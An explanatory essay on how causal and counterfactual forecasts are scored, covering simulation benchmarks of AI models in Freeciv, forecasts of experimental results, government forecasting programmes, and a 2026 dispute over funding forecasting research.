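To score a causal forecast, researchers need to see what happens both with and without the cause. IARPA, the agency behind the Good Judgment Project's tournament, later paid for research on counterfactual questions, which ask how events would have turned out if someone had acted differently. Intelligence agencies answer such questions whenever they review a failure and decide what they should have done. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that hardly anyone had measured whether the answers were accurate, so there was little evidence that agencies usually learned the right lessons.

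Nobody can rerun real history to check a counterfactual forecast, so IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. The podcast 80,000 Hours invited listeners to join a counterfactual tournament based on the strategy game Civilization V. IARPA's summary of the programme includes no accuracy figures, and none seem to have been published elsewhere.

The Forecasting Research Institute has published results from a similar approach, mostly for AI systems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free version of Civilization in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts what happens later. The researchers can also open the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government or the gold in its treasury, and let the game continue. Because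 they made the change themselves, nothing else in the game could have caused it. The researchers describe these first causal tests as demonstrations. Ten people also answered some ordinary forecast questions, and their average forecast did about as well as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

A larger version, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It continued each of eight games 1,000 times from turn 60 with different random events. If a civilisation loses its capital in 350 of the continuations, the true probability is about 35%. A forecast of 50% is then 15 points too high, and the researchers can tell this without hundreds of other questions to average out luck. They score only the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, which here is 0.0225.

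Researchers asked 24 AI models for forecasts about a game, revealed one true fact about what happened after turn 60, and asked again. The fact came from the game's normal course, so this tested conditional forecasting.

| Forecast after the fact was revealed | Average squared gap from the true probability |
|---|---|
| The true probability before the fact was known | 0.015 |
| The frequency in other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 |
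| The average AI model | 0.119 |

When the fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them too far or not far enough, so on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. No model did better than simply using the frequency from other games. The models may have been poor at forecasting Freeciv from a single report, so these results don't prove that conditional questions were the main difficulty. Even before the fact was revealed, no model had beaten that frequency on questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%.

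Lee and colleagues tested models on causal questions using a simulated epidemic in a population of 5,000. The models had to predict how many people would catch the disease if a share of the population were vaccinated on day 21 with a vaccine that cut the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, which is encouraging, but anyone who knows that vaccines prevent infections should beat it too. When nobody was vaccinated, only seven of 24 models beat a forecast calculated from standard epidemic equations. The test covered only four versions of the disease.

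So AI models can recognise an obvious cause and get the direction of its effect right, but there is little evidence that they can judge the size of less familiar effects. Alexander argues that such tests could still be informative, on the assumption that the difference in difficulty between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts is about the same in a game as in the real world. Lee and colleagues warn that Freeciv's opponents follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them may not carry over to people who adapt.

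### Forecasting the results of experiments

Researchers can also test causal forecasts with randomised experiments. If chance alone decides who joins a job training programme, the programme probably caused any large difference in employment between those who joined and those who didn't. If a forecaster predicted that difference beforehand, researchers can score the prediction against the result.

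The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt set up the Social Science Prediction Platform to collect forecasts of experimental results. Researchers describe an experiment before the results are known, and other people predict the effects. Recording these predictions also makes it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious.

In an earlier study, *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academic experts and others to forecast how 15 kinds of payment or encouragement would affect people's effort on a simple task. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of their individual forecasts. Academics with more citations or higher rank were no more accurate than the rest. Experts were better than non-experts at predicting the size of the effects, but not at ranking them. In forecasts of political events,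 averaging also helped a great deal and a forecaster's prestige helped very little.

Tetlock and his co-authors proposed settling scientific disputes with tournaments in which each side forecasts the results of experiments. For example, psychologists disagree about how far unconscious racial bias affects managers' decisions when the managers are accountable for them. Before an experiment begins, each side could stake its reputation on a forecast of the size of the effect. The approach suits decisions about programmes for individuals, such as training or medical care. It can't help directly with a decision to invade a country or leave a currency union, because governments don't make such decisions at random.

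### How far governments score themselves

In 1973 Henry Kissinger, who then ran American foreign policy, described policymaking as placing complicated bets about the future and said it would help to know the odds. Almost fifty years later, Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) judged in *Geopolitical Forecasting* that the US government's forecasting was still underdeveloped and relied mostly on qualitative analysis by experts.

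Intelligence analysts' forecasts have been better than their reputation in the cases where someone has scored them. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts distinguished very well between events that happened and events that didn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, which is easy to correct by moving their probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. But many of the forecasts were easy, and no outsiders answered the same questions, so we can't tell from the scores whether a careful newspaper reader would have done as well.

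Jeffrey Friedman found the opposite fault, overconfidence, when he tested nearly 2,000 national security officials, mostly from NATO countries, for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than two thirds of the time. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the Canadian analysts were writing reports on subjects they followed closely, while Friedman's officials gave quick answers to a wide range of questions, many of them about present facts. Officials may read well-calibrated reports and still be too sure of their own conclusions.

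Too much certainty can do harm. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports Tetlock's view that, on the evidence at the time, it was reasonable for analysts to think Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but not to be so certain. With a lower probability, the case for war might have been too weak. Nobody knows, because leaders who wanted a war for other reasons could have gone ahead on a 60% estimate.

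The British government created Cosmic Bazaar in 2020 to make scoring routine. According to Arc Digital, 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts there, using only public information. About 200 people took part regularly, and 30 to 40 questions were open at any time. That is about eight forecasts each, far too few to tell most participants' skill from luck, although the regulars must have made many more. The government did not publish the results, so outsiders can't compare the officials' accuracy with anyone else's.

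Britain has since closed its internal platform. The American intelligence agencies ran more than a dozen forecasting projects, but Arc Digital found that none of their tournaments was still active. Tetlock suspects that the agencies lost interest because the tournaments had embarrassed experienced professionals. Another possibility is that the forecasts didn't help officials enough to justify the effort. An agency could distinguish between these explanations if it had kept records of which forecasts its officials used.

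Probabilities can be useful in a meeting even if nobody scores them. Sherman Kent's colleagues found out how much they disagreed about Yugoslavia only when he asked them for odds. Officials who write down their probabilities before a discussion can see where they disagree and spend their time on that. This benefit comes from stating a probability at all, so it would be almost the same if every forecast were slightly less accurate.

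### The 2026 dispute over funding

Much of the money for forecasting research has come from donors in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways of doing good. In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked trader on Manifold, argued that they should stop funding it. He put their spending on forecasting at close to $100 million and said it had produced no visible improvement in decisions. By contrast, the same donors can count the hens no longer kept in cages and the lives saved by malaria programmes. He also thought that if forecasts were valuable, people would spend more on answers to important questions and less on new platforms and tools. In his view, forecasting appeals to its supporters because it is an enjoyable game that feels like useful work.

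Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied with examples. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, which helped inspire a large funder, Coefficient Giving, to pay for better tests. He said the institute had also influenced AI companies' rules on which safeguards they need as their models become more capable, and had advised senior American national security officials. He could not publish most of the details.

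Rosenberg also accepted much of the criticism. He was disappointed that experts and superforecasters had so often underestimated AI progress, and said that researchers still struggle to fit conditional forecasts of policies to officials' needs. He thought forecasting research had so far had much less effect than he had hoped. But he considered it fairer to compare his institute with think tanks and statistical projects, whose benefits are also diffuse and hard to measure, than with malaria programmes.

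Rosenberg's institute depends on this funding. Abramovitch would gain status if people valued forecasting more, so his criticism went against his own interest. That makes it more credible, though he could still be wrong.

The lack of visible benefits is weaker evidence than Abramovitch suggests. If forecasts made $10 billion of spending 1% more effective, they would repay the whole $100 million, and nobody would notice the improvement in the results. But this only shows that a benefit could exist. Rosenberg's examples show that forecasts influenced decisions, but not whether the decisions improved. A company that changed its safety rules because of a forecast made a better decision only if the forecast was better than what it would otherwise have relied on. Forecasters' record of underestimating AI gives some reason to doubt that it was.

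### What would settle it

The most convincing evidence would be a randomised trial in which some decisions, chosen by chance, come with forecasts and others don't. Foundations and aid agencies make hundreds of similar grants a year and could compare how the projects turned out. A simple version of this trial would need to be very large. Suppose forecasts change one decision in ten, and improve the outcomes of those decisions by a full standard deviation, which is a lot. The average improvement over all decisions is then only 0.1 standard deviations. With the usual 5% threshold and 80% power, each group needs:

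2 × (2.8 / 0.1)² = 1,568 decisions

A better design would have officials write down in advance what they would do at each probability, for example that they would fund a project if its chance of success were above 40%. The researchers would then know which decisions a forecast would change, and could randomly show or withhold the forecast only for those decisions. If the average improvement were one standard deviation, 16 decisions in each group would be enough. If a forecast would change one decision in ten, the researchers would need to start with about 320 decisions instead of 3,136.

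Writing down the plan would be useful even without a trial. If an official would do the same thing whether an event had a 20% or an 80% chance of happening, she doesn't need a forecast of it, however accurate.

Wars and financial crises are too rare and too different from each other for such a trial. Independent reviewers with access to the records could instead examine these cases, and Rosenberg's confidential ones, to check what the decision-makers intended before they saw the forecast, what they did afterwards, and whether the forecast was more accurate than their own estimate. The reviewers should examine a random sample of the institute's projects, because the institute would probably pick its successes.

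Nobody seems to have published a trial of this kind. Cost is becoming a weaker excuse for not running one. FutureSearch's forecast about colds cost $8, and at that price, forecasts for all 320 decisions would cost about $2,600.
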